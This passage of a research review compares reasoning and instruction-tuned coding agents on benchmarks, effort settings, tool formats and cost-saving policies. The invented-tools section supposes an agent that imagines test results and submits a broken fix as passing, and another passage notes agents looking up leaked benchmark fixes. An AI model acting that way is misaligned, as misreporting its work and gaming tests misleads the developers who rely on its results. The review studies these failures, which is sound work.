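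These models are also well behind current ones. None of them solved more than 34 percent of Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6-luna, the weakest GPT-5.6 model, solved 39 percent of version 2.1 even with thinking off.

### SHERLOC, where the reasoning version won easily

The strongest counterexample involves finding bugs. *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that gives a model an issue and four tools for viewing files, searching the code, listing the repository and tracing imports. The model has up to 20 turns to name the files and lines that need changing, and it cannot run or edit anything.

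The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B found 74.0 percent of the faulty files on SWE-bench Verified, while the instruction-tuned version found 10.2 percent. The two versions have the same size and architecture, and ran with the same prompts and tools.

Most of this gap comes from invalid output. In 87 percent of its attempts, the instruction-tuned version produced no answer the harness could read. All the faulty files it found must have come from the other 13 percent, which implies that it found roughly 78 percent of the faulty files in those attempts. Those issues may have been easier than average, but the figure doesn't suggest that the model was bad at finding bugs.

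In tests by Tamoyan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning stage, found 79.5 percent of the faulty files, close to the 81.3 percent that the best reasoning model found in the same harness. A large instruction-tuned model could evidently follow the protocol, so their conclusion that reasoning is critical for this kind of exploration does not seem to hold as a general rule.

The settings may also have hurt the smaller model. All bug-finding runs used a temperature of 0.99, which makes formatting errors more likely, while the instruction-tuned models that later repaired the bugs ran at 0.7.

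Lian and colleagues saw a similar collapse in actual repair. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B solved almost nothing, although it averaged 44 steps, compared with 16 to 26 with thinking on. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, the smaller Qwen3 models learned the two modes by copying the larger models' outputs, unlike the largest ones. Their direct mode may simply be weak at long tasks.

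In SHERLOC, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was the best model at finding bugs, and it used its tools on every issue. The same model solved 3 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. So a model can explore a repository well in one harness and fail nearly every task in another, although finding a file is easier than finishing a terminal task.

Reasoning from another model can also help an agent that doesn't reason. Tamoyan and colleagues gave diagnoses from the large Qwen3 reasoning model to Qwen3-Coder-30B, an instruction-tuned model for agentic coding. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 44.7 to 54.0 percent in SWE-agent and from 49.4 to 53.0 percent in OpenHands. Diagnoses from the smaller reasoning model did not help it. Even the large model's diagnoses lowered the success rate of MiniMax-M2.5, a stronger agent, by 4 to 5 points.

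### Five explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | Prediction for matched pairs | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | The gap closes when the reasoning version has practiced as an agent | Comparisons between models |
| Length incentives | Versions trained to reason longest lose most | Theory and one suggestive pair |
| Tool format | The gap depends on how the harness reads tool calls | An experiment with o1 |
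| Model size | Smaller pairs have larger gaps | Comparisons between models |
| Invented tools | Reasoning versions call missing tools more often | Experiments with small models |

Direct experiments support only two of the five explanations, tool format and invented tools, and neither experiment measured the gap between instruction-tuned coding agents and their reasoning versions. The other three are conjecture as explanations of that gap.

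### Training on problems with nothing to look up

Early reasoning models learned to reason on problems with a single checkable answer. DeepSeek-R1, for example, received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to Raschka, DeepSeek also tried using the reasoning itself as a training signal but found it did not help.

When a reasoning model trains on self-contained problems, it has no files to open or test results to read, so careful reasoning is almost always the right choice. In a repository, the same habit could lead it to work out what a file contains or whether a test passes when it could have checked. An instruction-tuned model trained on recorded agent runs has practiced looking these things up.

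Kimi K2 fits this explanation. Its reasoning version beat the instruction-tuned version on all three agent benchmarks in the table. *SWE-Edit* (2026), a study of how agents edit code, describes the reasoning version as having had substantial agent training. It can also reason again before each tool call.

Qwen3-Coder-30B, which Alibaba built for agentic coding, solves about half of SWE-bench Verified without a reasoning stage. It is about the same size as the instruction-tuned model that failed in SHERLOC, which also has no reasoning stage. The two models attempted different tasks in different harnesses, but a model of this size can work through many turns without reasoning.

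The technical reports give less support to the idea that instruction-tuned versions had more agent training than their reasoning counterparts. Both versions of IQuest-Coder share a long middle stage of training that includes agent trajectories with commands, error logs and test results. The reasoning version then trains on written-out reasoning and on tasks that reward such reasoning, while the instruction-tuned version trains on instructions and then on following them better. The IQuest-Coder report also describes reinforcement learning on real software tasks but does not make clear which version received it.

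The researchers credit the reasoning path with an ability to recover from errors in long tasks that ordinary instruction tuning largely lacks. Their SWE-bench Verified results show little sign of this advantage, since the reasoning version scored lower than the instruction-tuned version at two model sizes and only 0.8 points higher at the third.

Researchers trained InCoder-32B's reasoning version on corrected mistakes. A larger model wrote a program, ran it and used the error message to correct it, for up to four rounds. The researchers then combined the failed attempts and their error messages into one continuous piece of reasoning. To save time, they also trained a second model to predict what the compilers and simulators would return, and it predicted the outcome correctly 96.7 percent of the time.

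The training data could teach a habit that harms an agent. Its error messages came from a tool or a good imitation of one, but when the finished model reasons in the same style, it has to make up the results itself. This is speculation, since the paper does not test for it, but it would fit the drop from 74.8 to 70.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers call the two results comparable.

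Training data can change the habit. As described earlier, Qwen3 thinking models began to use a tool after two teams fine-tuned them on examples of tool use. Those experiments used mathematics and other short problems, so they do not show that such training would close the gap on Terminal-Bench.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a test case

Cuadron and colleagues gave DeepSeek's R1 and V3 similar overthinking scores, and they note that the two models also do about equally well on software engineering benchmarks. DeepSeek built R1 from V3 by training it mainly on single-answer problems, so R1 should overthink more than V3 if that kind of training causes overthinking.

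Cuadron and colleagues suggest that R1 avoided overthinking because it had little reinforcement learning on software engineering and because it is very large, with 671 billion parameters. This is a guess, since they did not vary either factor. The first reason also contradicts the training-task explanation, which predicts that a reasoning model without such training would do worse.

Later versions of the two models did behave differently in SHERLOC. R1 found 73.6 percent of the faulty files and V3 found 79.5 percent, a larger gap than the variation between repeated runs. R1 also took fewer turns on average (3.2, compared with 4.7 for V3) and answered 10 percent of the issues without using any tool, while V3 used a tool on every issue.

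Skipping the tools explains very little of the gap, although it looks like the predicted habit. R1 found 69.3 percent of the faulty files when it used no tool, compared with 73.6 percent when it did. If it had done as well without tools as with them, its overall result would have risen by less than half a point. R1 also named exactly the right set of files more often than V3, on 65.2 percent of issues compared with 60.2 percent. V3 found more of the faulty files partly because it named more files overall.

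Tamoyan and colleagues instead suspect that the prompt is the cause. R1 has no separate system prompt for the harness's usual instructions, so it may follow them less closely. The researchers did not test this by moving the instructions.

### How developers train effort levels

Training can also reward length unintentionally. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, a correct answer after 50,000 tokens gets the same reward as one after 500. If longer reasoning helps even slightly on the training problems, training favors it because the reward doesn't penalize the extra tokens.

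To offer several effort levels, a developer has to make length matter. The companies that sell effort settings publish little about how they do it, but two basic methods are easy to describe. One is a length penalty, which subtracts a small price for every reasoning token from the reward. A high price teaches the model to be brief, so the developer can use a high price for low effort and a low price for high effort. Training at each level then looks for the behavior that maximizes

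S − λL

where S is the average success rate on the training tasks, L is the average number of reasoning tokens and λ is the price per token.

In theory, this makes higher effort at least as successful on average. Let S₁ and L₁ be the best result at the high price λ₁, and S₂ and L₂ the best result at the lower price λ₂. Each is the best choice at its own price, so

S₁ − λ₁L₁ ≥ S₂ − λ₁L₂

S₂ − λ₂L₂ ≥ S₁ − λ₂L₁

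Adding the two lines gives (λ₁ − λ₂)(L₂ − L₁) ≥ 0. Since λ₂ is lower than λ₁, the model reasons at least as long under λ₂. The second line then gives S₂ − S₁ ≥ λ₂(L₂ − L₁) ≥ 0, so its average success rate is also at least as high.

The guarantee covers only the average over the training tasks, and only if training finds the best behavior. Suppose that 80 percent of those tasks are mathematics problems and 20 percent are repository tasks, and that the model can learn one of two habits:

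| Habit | Mathematics | Repository tasks | Average success | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 60% | 50% | 58% | 2,000 |
| Long reasoning | 80% | 45% | 73% | 10,000 |

With a penalty of 3 points per 1,000 tokens, short reasoning scores 58 − 6 = 52 and long reasoning scores 73 − 30 = 43, so the model learns to be brief. With a penalty of 1 point, short reasoning scores 56 and long reasoning scores 63, so it learns to reason at length. A user who then raises the effort setting on repository tasks gets a success rate 5 points lower, even though training worked as intended.

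A model that could distinguish the two kinds of task would do even better, because it would reason at length only about mathematics. Good training should therefore remove many of these losses, though they are more likely on tasks unlike those in the training mix.

In the second method, the developer gives the model a token budget for each attempt, and the model learns to finish within it. A larger budget can't hurt a model that stops when it has the answer, but a plain budget doesn't reward stopping early.

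Companies offer different versions of these controls. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) lists a token limit at Anthropic (since replaced by effort levels), named levels at OpenAI and Google, and an on-off switch at the cloud provider Together AI. Google's lowest setting on Gemini 3 Flash still allowed a little reasoning.

None of these methods checks that a higher level solves every task a lower level solves. The lost tasks that Sun and colleagues counted would therefore need no special cause even if chance played no part.

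Length incentives are a weaker explanation for the gap between paired models. In the effort comparisons described earlier, reasoning models usually solved fewer tasks at low effort than at high effort. If long reasoning were the main problem, lowering the effort should usually have helped.

InCoder-32B offers a hint that training on short reasoning traces may help a reasoning model keep its performance as an agent. In the training data for its reasoning version, the median length of reasoning per step was 91 characters for agentic coding and 19,015 for GPU programming. The paper attributes the short agentic traces to the number of turns, since an agent only has to decide its next action at each step. This reasoning version roughly matched its instruction-tuned counterpart on both versions of Terminal-Bench, while the reasoning version of the largest IQuest-Coder, from an overlapping team,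 scored far below its own counterpart. The IQuest report gives no comparable lengths, so the difference could just as well come from other parts of the training.

### The format of tool calls

Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 at high effort with text commands and with native function calling. With native function calling, its success rate rose from 29.1 to 47.7 percent and its average overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. If each run covered about 100 tasks, a gap in success this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

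This effect is far larger than the 8 points o1 gained from higher effort, and both runs used the same model. Fewer malformed commands could explain part of it. The format could also have lowered the overthinking score directly, because a model that sends separate structured calls has fewer chances to take rogue actions (several actions in a single message).

Lower overthinking probably can't explain the whole gain. In the study's regression for reasoning models, each additional point on the overthinking scale is associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Even if that link were causal, a drop of 1.38 on the scale would account for only about 11 of the 18.6 percentage points gained.

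The researchers also cite a separate function-calling benchmark, on which o1's multi-turn score rose only from 36 to 41 percent with native calls. They infer that the format alone cannot account for the jump on SWE-bench. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because small differences per call can add up in a long task. Suppose an agent needs 30 calls and any bad call ruins the attempt. Raising the share of good calls from 98 to 99.5 percent would then raise its chance of finishing without a bad call from 55 percent (0.98³⁰) to 86 percent. Real agents can often recover from a bad call, so the true effect would be smaller.

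A tool-request format that doesn't suit the model can hurt either the instruction-tuned or the reasoning version. In SHERLOC, which reads tool requests from the model's text, the instruction-tuned version failed. Reasoning models also benefit from SHERLOC's repair of malformed requests whose meaning is clear. Without this repair, the overall score for finding the right files fell from 63.2 to 59.1 on 100 test issues.

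Reasoning versions are not generally worse at writing function calls, since they beat their instruction-tuned counterparts on the function-calling benchmark BFCL V3 in four of the five pairs with scores for both. The reasoning version of the largest IQuest-Coder scored 12.5 points higher than its instruction-tuned counterpart on BFCL V3 but 22.5 points lower on Terminal-Bench. If tool format caused that loss, the problem must be in how the Terminal-Bench harness took commands. Running both versions with native calls and with text commands could test this.

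### Model size

Smaller models had higher overthinking scores, but the difference in scores between reasoning and instruction-tuned versions did not widen at smaller sizes. The scores therefore don't show that reasoning does more damage in smaller models.

IQuest-Coder comes in three sizes with the same training recipe. The next table gives the change in points from the instruction-tuned version to the reasoning version, including results on Mind2Web, a benchmark of website navigation:

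| Size | Terminal-Bench 1 | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-bench Verified | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −1.2 | −4.3 | −6.2 | −29.7 |
| 14B | −10.0 | −2.8 | −2.6 | −18.4 |
| 40B | −22.5 | −10.7 | +0.8 | −16.7 |

The losses from reasoning shrink with model size on SWE-bench Verified and Mind2Web, as expected if small size causes them. But on both versions of Terminal-Bench, the largest IQuest-Coder model lost the most, and Qwen3-235B, which is larger still, also lost. Size may matter, but it can't be the main reason for the Terminal-Bench gap.

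The clearest evidence that the effect depends on model size comes from a test without agents. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Coder models to think step by step before writing a short program. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, this lowered the success rate of the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model from 64.6 to 49.4 percent. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the change could be due to chance.

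Part of the loss came from a limit of 512 tokens per answer. The small model wrote longer answers, and 13 more of them hit the limit and failed. But it solved 25 fewer problems, so at least 12 of the losses had another cause. Ghoshal and colleagues suspect that the explanatory text competes with the code. These models had no training in long reasoning, and the same prompt helped their versions without instruction tuning. The result is a reason for caution about asking a very small model to reason, but it is weak evidence about models trained to do so.

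### Invented tools

A reasoning version may also be more likely to try to use tools that do not exist. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests that each required one particular tool, such as a clock for the current time in a named town, but withheld that tool. The requests covered 296 tools. In one condition the model had no tools, and in the other it had one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response in both was to admit that the request couldn't be met. A judge model counted how often the tested model instead invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

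| Model | Change | No tool offered | Irrelevant tool offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruction-tuned → trained on R1's outputs | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned → trained on R1's outputs | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking off → on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking off → on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before → after tool training without reasoning | 34.8% → 41.4% | 54.7% → 63.6% |
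| Qwen2.5-7B | Before → after tool training with reasoning | 34.8% → 90.2% | 54.7% → 100% |

The last two rows come closest to a controlled experiment on reasoning training. Yin and colleagues trained the same model twice on the same tool-use tasks with the same reward, but required it to think before acting in only one run. Error rates rose far more in that run. After a separate run on school mathematics alone, the model also became more likely to invent tools.

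However, the two tool-training runs did not produce equally skilled models. The model that reasoned raised its average reward from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other reached only 0.28. Some of the difference in invented tools may therefore come from how well each model learned to use tools in general. Comparing the models at a point where they had earned the same reward would help separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of tool skill.

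Turning on thinking in an already trained model had a much smaller effect. With no tool available, Qwen3-8B went from about 12 errors to 16 in 296 requests, and Qwen3-32B went from 15 to 26. Only Qwen3-8B with an irrelevant tool showed a large increase. The training seems to matter more than the reasoning text.

The model that became much more prone to inventing tools also became better at using real ones. Its score on a multi-turn part of BFCL rose from 13.6 to 23.5 percent, and its ability to follow instructions barely changed. Calling tools readily is useful when the right tool is available, as it normally is for a coding agent.

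For a coding agent, the harm depends on what happens after the call. Suppose the agent fixing `parse_duration` calls `run_tests`, a tool its harness does not offer. The harness returns an error, and the agent can run the tests through the shell instead, which takes one extra step. If the agent also imagines the result in its reasoning, it may believe the tests passed and submit the first, broken fix. Yin and colleagues did not test coding agents, so it is unknown how often reasoning versions do this in a repository.

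## Why does the bill rise, and which ways of spending less keep the success rate?

Higher effort raises the bill because the agent writes more and makes more calls, and the model rereads the conversation so far on each call. Choosing a lower effort level for every task saves money, but the agent usually solves fewer tasks. Starting at low effort and retrying only the failures at high effort keeps the success rate higher, provided there is a way to check whether a fix works without relying on the agent.

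### Cost per success

Weinberger and Hozez measure efficiency by cost per success. On a benchmark, this is the total bill, including failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks solved.

*Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026), a guide from Anthropic, describes a case where a higher success rate offsets much of the added cost of more effort. On the 50 hardest tasks of the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Claude Fable 5 solves 11.5 percent at low effort for $5.35 per task, and 30.9 percent at max effort for $19.00. The cost per task more than triples, but the cost per success rises only from about $47 to $61.

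Low effort costs less per success, but max effort can still be the better choice. Max effort costs $13.65 more per task and solves about 19 more tasks in every hundred, so each additional success costs about $70. That price is worth paying if a solved task is worth $100 to the developer, but not if it is worth $60.

Additional successes usually get more expensive as effort rises. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports these results for GPT-5.4 on 80 Terminal-Bench tasks in an experimental harness. The last two columns follow from the others:

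| Effort | Tasks solved | Total cost | Total tokens | Cost per success | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | $19.11 | 22.5 million | $0.55 | – |
| Medium | 40 | $27.36 | 10.2 million | $0.68 | $1.65 |
| High | 43 | $37.88 | 6.5 million | $0.88 | $3.51 |

The bill doubled even though the number of tokens fell by 71 percent. Most of the tokens at low effort were probably earlier text that the model reread, which is billed at a much lower rate than newly written text. Ranking the three settings by token count would have given the wrong order of cost.

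The token bill also excludes the time people spend checking and fixing the agent's work. Lecture slides from UT Austin use a measure that includes it: the total cost, with human review and rework, divided by the number of accepted results. If a programmer takes half an hour to reject a wrong patch, that time can cost more than the attempt that produced it.

### Why input grows faster than the number of calls

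The harness sends the whole conversation at every call. Suppose that the system prompt, tool descriptions and task take up c tokens, and that each call adds d tokens of reasoning, commands and tool results. The first call reads c tokens, the second c + d and the third c + 2d. Over N calls, the model reads

Nc + dN(N − 1)/2

input tokens. With c = 5,000 and d = 2,000, 14 calls read 252,000 tokens and 28 calls read 896,000. Twice as many calls therefore read 3.6 times as much input. If the harness keeps the reasoning in the prompt, the customer pays for each thought once as output and again as input at every later call.

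Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores its processed version of the earlier prompt and charges 10 percent of the normal input rate to reuse it, according to Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude*. Storing new text costs 1.25 times the normal rate. At these prices, the 14 calls cost as much as 61,000 ordinary input tokens and the 28 calls as much as 157,000, so doubling the number of calls still multiplies the input bill by 2.6.

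The length of the fixed part of the prompt depends on the harness. Weinberger and Hozez found that Claude Code sends a prefix 12 to 15 times as long as that of Pi, a smaller harness, and takes two to seven times as many turns. On the same small tasks, Claude Code's cost per success was 5 to 30 times as high, at similar success rates. Changing only the effort setting does not remove this difference.

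### The price of high effort on easy tasks

Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, to measure how much extra effort costs when it doesn't raise the success rate. On such tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol made nearly twice as many calls at extra high effort as at low, and its average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

Input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60, a factor of 3.5, which is about what the formula predicts without caching. Charges for the model's output, including its reasoning, rose from about $0.10 to $0.64. More rereading therefore explains a little under half of the increase, and more writing explains the rest.

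Agents made some of the extra calls to look up the leaked fixes. In the corrected environment, the highest reasoning setting still cost 1.8 to 25.6 times as much as the lowest, depending on the model.

On the longer tasks of DeepSWE, the cost of a task solved at every effort level rose between low and extra high effort by a factor of 4.2 for GPT-5.6-sol and 5.2 for Claude Sonnet 5. Input made up 69 to 91 percent of the cost at every setting, and reasoning made up at most 15 percent, so making reasoning tokens free would lower these bills only slightly.

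Sun and colleagues also put a price on the time a user spends waiting. They estimate the wait by dividing the number of tokens the model writes by its speed, then multiply it by the average American wage, $33.54 an hour. For GPT-5.6-sol at extra high effort, about six minutes of waiting raises the cost of a SWE-Bench Pro task from $1.24 to $4.62. The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, so it is too high for someone who works on something else while the agent runs. It also leaves out the time tools take to run.

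### Turning reasoning off can cost more

Switching reasoning off made GPT-5.6-luna more expensive. On tasks it solved at every reasoning level, it made 21.5 calls with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. Switching reasoning off removed the charge for reasoning, but input charges rose from $0.0021 to $0.0258 per task.

A short thought before a command can save the agent from running several commands that teach it little. Without that thought, the agent has to learn by trial, and each trial adds a call that rereads everything before it. Reasoning doesn't always reduce the bill, however. When GPT-5.6-sol fixed the validator described earlier, it was by far cheaper with reasoning off. A developer has to measure the cost of a whole trajectory, because the price of a single call doesn't predict how many calls will follow.

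### Lowering the effort setting

The best measurement of what a lower setting saves comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenEconomizer*. They ran five combinations of harness and model on 277 SWE-bench tasks, three times at each effort level. The table gives success rates, with the change in cost compared with high effort in parentheses:

| Harness and model | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
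| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 70.0% (−26.6%) | 65.1% (−45.5%) |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 74.0% | 72.2% (−16.8%) | 70.4% (−31.0%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-terra | 73.8% | 69.6% (−25.7%) | 65.3% (−33.0%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-sol | 80.1% | 76.7% (−28.9%) | 69.8% (−43.9%) |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 5 | 75.0% | 72.6% (−25.4%) | 65.9% (−41.9%) |

The success rate fell with each reduction in effort. At low effort, it fell by between 3.6 and 10.3 percentage points, well beyond the variation between the three runs. The tasks are public, so looked-up fixes could explain some of the advantage of high effort, but success also rose from low to high effort on DeepSWE.

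Cost per success, however, was roughly 24 to 37 percent lower at low effort than at high effort in all five rows. A team that minimized this number would always choose low effort and leave up to ten more tasks in every hundred unsolved. Low effort suits a team that has another way to deal with those tasks, such as a second attempt.

### Starting low and retrying failures

Sun and colleagues call one such policy naïve laddering. The agent attempts a task at its lowest reasoning level. If an external check rejects the result, the agent starts again from scratch at the highest level. On Terminal-Bench, naïve laddering raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0 to 88.6 percent and cut the cost by 17.4 percent, compared with a single attempt at extra high effort. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0 to 84.3 percent at 30.5 percent lower cost.

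Laddering saves money only under a condition that is easy to derive. Let p be the share of tasks that the first attempt solves, C₁ its average cost, and C₂ the average cost of a high-effort attempt on those solved tasks. Every task incurs C₁, while the policy avoids C₂ on a share p of them. It therefore costs less than always using high effort if

C₁ < pC₂

A model that rarely succeeds at low effort, or whose low effort is not much cheaper, will miss this mark. The next table shows how laddering changed the cost on Terminal-Bench compared with always using the top setting:

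| Model | Solved by first attempt | Change in API bill | Change including waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 78% | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 76% | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 65% | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49% | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | 31% | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72% | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56% | +88.3% | +54.2% |

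GLM-5.2 has no low setting, so its first attempt already runs at high effort. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the first attempts alone must have cost at least 88 percent as much as running every task at max, because the retries cover only some of the tasks. Laddering still raised the success rate of all eight models, but it also raised the cost for half of them.

### What would be a fair comparison?

Laddering's gain in success comes partly from its extra attempt. A task counts as solved under laddering if either of two attempts passes, while the fixed setting gets only one. Because outcomes vary between runs, a second attempt at the same effort would also solve some of the failed tasks. A fair test would give every policy the same number of attempts and the same check.

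Sun and colleagues ran this comparison on the repeated attempts from DeepSWE. Each policy allows one attempt and, if that fails, one fresh retry. The levels are low and extra high, except for GLM-5.2, where they are high and max.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then extra high | Extra high, then extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
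| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

Laddering solved more tasks than two low-effort attempts for every model, so the higher setting clearly adds something beyond a second try. Two high-effort attempts always solved the most tasks, but laddering cost 10 to 38 percent less, with a success rate 3 to 14 percentage points lower.

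Whether that is a good trade depends on the model. With GPT-5.6-luna, each additional success from starting at extra high effort costs less than a dollar, so there is little reason to start low. Each additional success costs about $70 with GPT-5.6-sol and about $130 with Claude Sonnet 5.

*Escalate on Failure* (Hudes, 2026) found that a model solved more exercises when thinking was turned on after four failed attempts than when it stayed off, even though the model was allowed fewer attempts in total. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, running on a workstation, worked on the 225 short exercises of Aider Polyglot and saw the test output after each failure. With up to ten attempts without thinking, it solved 205. With up to four attempts without thinking and then up to four with it, it solved 215 to 217 in three runs.

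The difference arose after the fourth try. In the ten-try run, 27 exercises were then still unsolved, and six more tries without thinking solved seven of them. In the escalating runs, tries with thinking solved 15 or 16 of the 24 to 26 that remained. Repetition alone does not explain the gain, but its exact size is uncertain because Hudes ran the ten-try policy only once and chose the switching points on the same exercises.

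Clearing the conversation before the thinking tries raised the total to 222 and 219, which suggests that a record of failed attempts does more harm than good. Switching on thinking after two failures instead of four did not clearly raise the success rate, and it took longer because more exercises reached the slow thinking stage. None of the escalating runs finished sooner than the ten quick tries.

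### When the check is unreliable

In both experiments, the check was the benchmark's own test suite, the same one that decides the final score. A developer fixing a new bug rarely has tests that are equally good. Take rounded numbers for GPT-5.6-sol, which solves 76 percent of tasks at low effort and gains 12 points from the retry. If the check wrongly accepts a share f of the failed fixes, those never get a retry, and the final success rate is

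76 + 12(1 − f) percent

This drops below the 83 percent for a single extra high attempt once f exceeds about 0.42. The result is worse if the check also rejects correct fixes, because the developer then pays for an unneeded second attempt that may fail.

The agent's own tests are a weak substitute, because a patch can pass them and still fail the hidden tests, as happened in the Qwen3.6-27B runs described earlier. Where no test exists, a judge model can choose between attempts, as Cuadron and colleagues did with their overthinking score.

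### Letting the model choose its effort

A model that could tell hard tasks from easy ones could choose its effort level without a failed attempt first. Sun and colleagues gave each model the task description and the list of effort levels, and asked it to choose the lowest level at which it expected to succeed. The models did not consistently do better than random choice. On the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Kimi K3 matched the 79.5 percent success rate of random choice and saved 3.1 percent of the cost.

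A task's description often leaves out what makes the task hard. The `parse_duration` issue looks trivial as described, but it isn't if other modules rely on the function rejecting spaces. An agent can learn whether they do only by searching the repository.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues calculate the result of an ideal chooser that always picks the cheapest successful attempt. No real method can reach this bound, because the chooser knows the outcomes in advance and benefits from luck when a level happens to succeed once.

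### Telling the agent when to stop

A prompt can set limits without changing the effort level. Weinberger and Hozez wrote one that defines the scope, asks for the smallest sufficient change and tells the agent to stop once the acceptance criteria pass. On clearly specified tasks, it reduced one model's reasoning. For the other models, it did not measurably raise costs or remove useful diagnosis.

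On the ambiguous task described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 failed three of five runs under such an instruction and none of five under the plain prompt. With so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Because the agent had missed the file with the requirements, Weinberger and Hozez recommend keeping an explicit instruction to look for evidence in the repository. A developer who writes "stop when the tests pass" should therefore also name the documents the agent has to read first.

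Repeated checking looks like the best target for such a rule, but removing redundant checks would save far less than the difference in cost between runs suggests. Runs with three or more redundant checks had a median cost 18 times that of runs with none. They made only 2.5 times as many tool calls, which by the formula above would multiply the input by about five. Much of the cost gap must come from other differences between the runs, such as a more expensive model or harness.

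The harness also changes how much an effort limit can save. Weinberger and Hozez tested the same automatic effort control with Claude Sonnet 5 in two harnesses on five small tasks. The control cut the cost by about 19 percent in Claude Code and by 75 percent in DeepSeek Harness, which requests heavy reasoning on every call by default. In DeepSeek Harness, the agent succeeded in all 15 runs both with and without the control, so the test doesn't show whether the control would lower the success rate on harder tasks.

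### Cutting costs without cutting effort

Li and colleagues left the effort setting at high and looked for wasted spending. On 60 profiled tasks, the harness sent descriptions of 23 tools with every call, but the agent never used more than seven in any one repository. The agent also repeatedly worked out the same facts about a repository, such as how to run its tests. The ten failed attempts accounted for 32 percent of the total cost.

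The controller, a program outside the agent, learns from earlier tasks in the same repository. It removes tools the agent doesn't use and adds short notes about the repository to the prompt. If the agent appears stuck, a judge model reviews its recent actions. The controller first suggests a different approach and ends the attempt only if the loop continues. Repeated errors alone would be a poor signal, because 36 of the 50 successful runs also repeated an error.

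The controller reduced the average cost by 18.4 to 30.9 percent across the five combinations of harness and model. The success rate rose in four of them and fell by one percentage point with Claude Opus 4.8. This is the strongest result of any remedy tested on repository tasks, because the controller saves as much as medium effort does without the same loss of success. Removing tools saved the most on its own, 13 percent with Sonnet 5 and 18 percent with Opus 4.8, which makes sense because it shortens every call.

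The method needs a series of tasks in one repository. It cost more than the plain agent at first in five of the six repositories, but by the sixth task it was cheaper in all of them. It also learned from the benchmark's result on each earlier task. A company would need a substitute for that result, such as whether a reviewer accepted the change. Simpler tools did not reliably lower costs. A program that compresses command output raised costs in 12 of 30 comparisons, and a map of the repository's code raised them in 15.

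### Training agents to vary their effort

In *ARES*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to set an agent's reasoning effort before each step. For their training data, they took successful high-effort trajectories and found, for each action, the lowest effort level that reproduced it in at least two of three tries. The trained model cut reasoning tokens by up to 52.7 percent compared with constant high effort, with little loss of success. Constant low effort, by contrast, lowered the performance of gpt-oss-20b by nearly 20 percent.

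Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, start from the idea that one good plan can support several later actions. They remove the reasoning from one step of a successful trajectory and measure how much the probability of that step's action and of each later action falls. If none falls by more than a set amount, they treat the reasoning as unnecessary and train the model to act directly at that step. This reduced reasoning tokens by 32 to 80 percent on four benchmarks, with success rates similar to those from ordinary training.

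Neither team tested agents in software repositories. Their benchmarks cover online shopping, customer service, web research and similar work, where one step often has one right action. In a repository, several commands can reveal the same fact, so a method that looks for the exact original action could overestimate how much reasoning a step needs.

Training on software tasks can also lead to longer reasoning. *Maco-RL* (2026) tracked one model during training on several kinds of task. The model's reasoning per step rose from about 343 to 492 tokens on software engineering tasks and fell from 338 to 181 in another coding environment, where it learned to take more, shorter steps. An agent that has learned to adapt its reasoning length to the task may therefore use more tokens on repository work.

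A penalty on reasoning tokens alone might teach a model to reason less but make more calls, and extra calls are what made GPT-5.6-luna more expensive with reasoning off. Kimi K3's developers penalize trajectories that exceed a token budget, which for agents covers the text of tool calls as well as reasoning. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie et al., 2026) instead fine-tunes coding agents on examples chosen for short, efficient paths to a fix. It reports higher success with fewer tokens, but the system also filters the agent's proposed actions while it runs, so the shorter examples may not account for all of the improvement.

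### What Anthropic advises

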